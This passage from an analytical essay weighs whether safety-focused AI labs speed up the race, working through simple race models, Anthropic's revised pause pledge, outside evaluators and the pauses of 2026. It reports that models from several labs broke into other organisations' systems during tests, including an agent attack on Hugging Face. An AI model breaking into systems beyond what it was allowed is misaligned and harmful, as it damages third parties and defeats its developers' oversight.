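Critics reply that each new competitor speeds everyone up, and Amodei partly agrees. He writes that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic leads others to race on both capabilities and safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, claims in its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*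 that Anthropic's focus on coding has advanced self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company has. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

### When joining makes things safer

The two sides disagree about quantities, which an example with invented numbers can separate. Suppose a cautious lab thinks its own victory would be 80% safe and its rival's 60% safe. If it stays out, the rival wins and the outcome is 60% safe. If it enters, it wins with probability $w$, and the added competition costs each side $d$ points of safety. Entering helps if

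$$w(80-d)+(1-w)(60-d)>60,\quad\text{or}\quad d<20w$$

If the lab wins half the time, entry helps only if competition does less than 10 points of harm. The limit falls to 4 points if the lab wins a fifth of the time.

In a Race to the Top, the cautious lab does some good even when it loses, because its example makes the rival safer. If the rival becomes 6 points safer, the limit for an even race rises from 10 points to 13. Amodei's argument depends on this benefit being large, and his critics' argument depends on $d$ being large.

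How much competition raises the chance of disaster probably depends on how many labs are already racing. The table shows the increase in Gan's model and in the simple model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. It assumes that each newcomer is 20 points safer than the labs already there and that all labs are equally likely to win.

| Newcomer | Gain from its greater care | Cost in the simple model | Cost in Gan's model |
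|---|---|---|---|
| Second lab | 10 points | 20 points | Not calculated |
| Third lab | 7 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Fourth lab | 5 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fifth lab | 4 points | 1 point | 0 |

Joining a crowded race does less harm than starting one. In Gan's model, adding a fifth lab does no further harm because the first four already use almost all their compute for research and can't go much faster. On these numbers, OpenAI had a weaker case for entering than Anthropic did, because Google DeepMind had few serious rivals in 2015 but several by 2021. The table doesn't show whether Anthropic's entry helped, since the two models give different results for the third and fourth labs.

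The ratings of 80% and 60% also come from the lab that wants to enter, and people who start a lab because they distrust the others are likely to overrate themselves. If the new lab's victory would be only 70% safe, the limit in an even race falls to 5 points. If it would be no safer than its rival's, any added risk from racing makes entry harmful.

### How a mission can increase the pressure to win

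A lab that cares about safety may still give up some of it to win. The lab in the example thinks an even race would be 70% safe, so it would give up as many as 10 points of its own safety to be certain of winning, even if it cared only about the outcome and not about who got the credit.

If the rival also thinks it is the safer lab, by the same margin, it will reason the same way. Suppose both give up 10 percentage points of safety and the race stays even. Each now thinks its own victory would be 70% safe and the other's 50% safe, so each expects a 60% chance of a safe outcome, the same as the cautious lab expected before it entered.

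A mission can also raise enmity. A firm that wants only profit loses only money by coming second, but a lab loses much more if it believes its rival would use AGI to oppress people or hand it to a government that would. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 allows full safety at an enmity of 0.3 but means a 67% chance of disaster at 0.9. Amodei argues that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That may be right, but it raises enmity towards Chinese labs, while OpenAI's charter clause would lower enmity towards careful labs.

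### One public-purpose firm among profit-seekers

Economists have studied markets in which a firm with a public purpose, such as a state-owned bank, competes with private companies. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) finds that the public firm can do more good by pursuing profit if it has enough private rivals.

A small example shows why. Firms sell the same product, and the price is 10 minus the total quantity sold. Each firm's cost is half the square of its output, so every extra unit costs more than the last. A firm with a public purpose produces until its last unit costs as much as customers pay for it, while the others stop earlier to keep the price up. The table gives the combined gain of customers and firms.

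| Profit-seeking rivals | The other firm serves the public | The other firm also seeks profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 40.8 |

The public-purpose firm produces twice as much as each of its rivals, at a higher cost per unit. The extra output is worthwhile against one or two rivals because it lowers the price. With three or more rivals, competition already keeps the price low, so the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

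A safety-minded lab has the opposite problem, since it may want to sell less of a product it thinks dangerous. In the same market, one profit-seeking rival would replace a third of whatever the lab stopped selling, and four rivals would replace two-thirds. In Gan's model, rivals instead slow down somewhat when one lab holds back, because they are racing for a final prize and no longer have to go as fast to win it. Real labs want both the customers and the prize, so it is unclear which response is stronger.

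### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't take those precautions in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that promise. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's new policy says that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

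Anthropic replaced the old promise with two conditional ones, which apply to models that could do the work of its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong precautions, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

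The first promise fits race models, which predict that a leader can be more careful about safety when its lead is longer. But the typical record-holder on Epoch AI's index has led for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic would rarely have the evidence it requires. The second promise no longer applies if a single competitor is careless. Together, the promises restrain Anthropic when it has almost won or when everyone else is already careful, whereas the old pledge covered the dangerous cases in between. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

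Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a level, and that one company might be unable to take the strongest precautions. According to a RAND study, for example, it is "currently not possible" to provide security that would stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. A lab with no rivals would face these problems too, although it could respond by waiting.

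### The pauses of 2026

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's models carried out three break-ins in May, which Google disclosed in September after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its models after reviewing 141,000 test runs.

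OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta, which has no comparable safety mission, also delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| When | Lab | What it held back | Earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
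| By mid-September | Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Muse broke into another company during a test |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by six weeks | None that prompted it, according to Anthropic |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, both because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which could help rivals verify a slowdown but doesn't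 slow a lab down by itself.

### What became of the promise on evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

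METR is the only evaluator with that access. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties.

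OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the access the assessors get falls well short of Altman's promise.

The projects last weeks or months, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower project than the survey it had proposed. The terms still constrain OpenAI somewhat, since it can't remove a finding from the reports of Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, just because it is unfavourable.

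In October OpenAI had also fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the firings may make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

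On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

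Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical lead on Epoch AI's index. With Gan's numbers, a delay of that length would reduce a lab's chance of beating a given rival from 50% to about 47%, which is a small loss in a race for one final prize. Amodei also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next, but Anthropic will try only 14 days, which is a fair indication of how much it is willing to do alone.

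### Mission, liability, regulation or reputation

Fear of liability could explain the pauses that followed the break-ins, because the victims were identifiable companies that could sue. It explains Anthropic's November delay less well, since no incident prompted that delay. However, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November to stop what they called an "unlawful path to disaster".

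Regulation also looked more likely by then. In the November elections, voters chose restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of 45 local and state ballots on data centres, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. A lab that expects new rules loses little by following them early, and it gains if the rules then apply to its rivals. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation alongside the delay, including mandatory testing and limits on self-improving AI. A lab that sincerely wanted a slower race would propose the same thing, so the proposal doesn't show whether the motive was safety or competitive advantage.

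Reputation is the hardest motive to separate from mission, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics including two Nobel laureates said in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that the company was racing to build the technology it warned about. The delay came twelve days later, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost much, although a share price can move for many reasons in one morning.

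Labs without a safety mission have shown some restraint too. Google DeepMind wrote a safety framework, Meta delayed a model, and both Google and Meta promised outside audits in the White House Accord, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Accidents and public pressure seem enough to produce a short pause. Anthropic's mission probably explains some of what it did beyond that, such as giving up its veto over METR's reports. But OpenAI also had a safety mission and conceded much less to its evaluators, so founding a lab for safety doesn't reliably make it behave differently.

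In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Waiting longer while rivals released better models would set Anthropic back far more than the first six weeks, and would be much stronger evidence that its mission matters.
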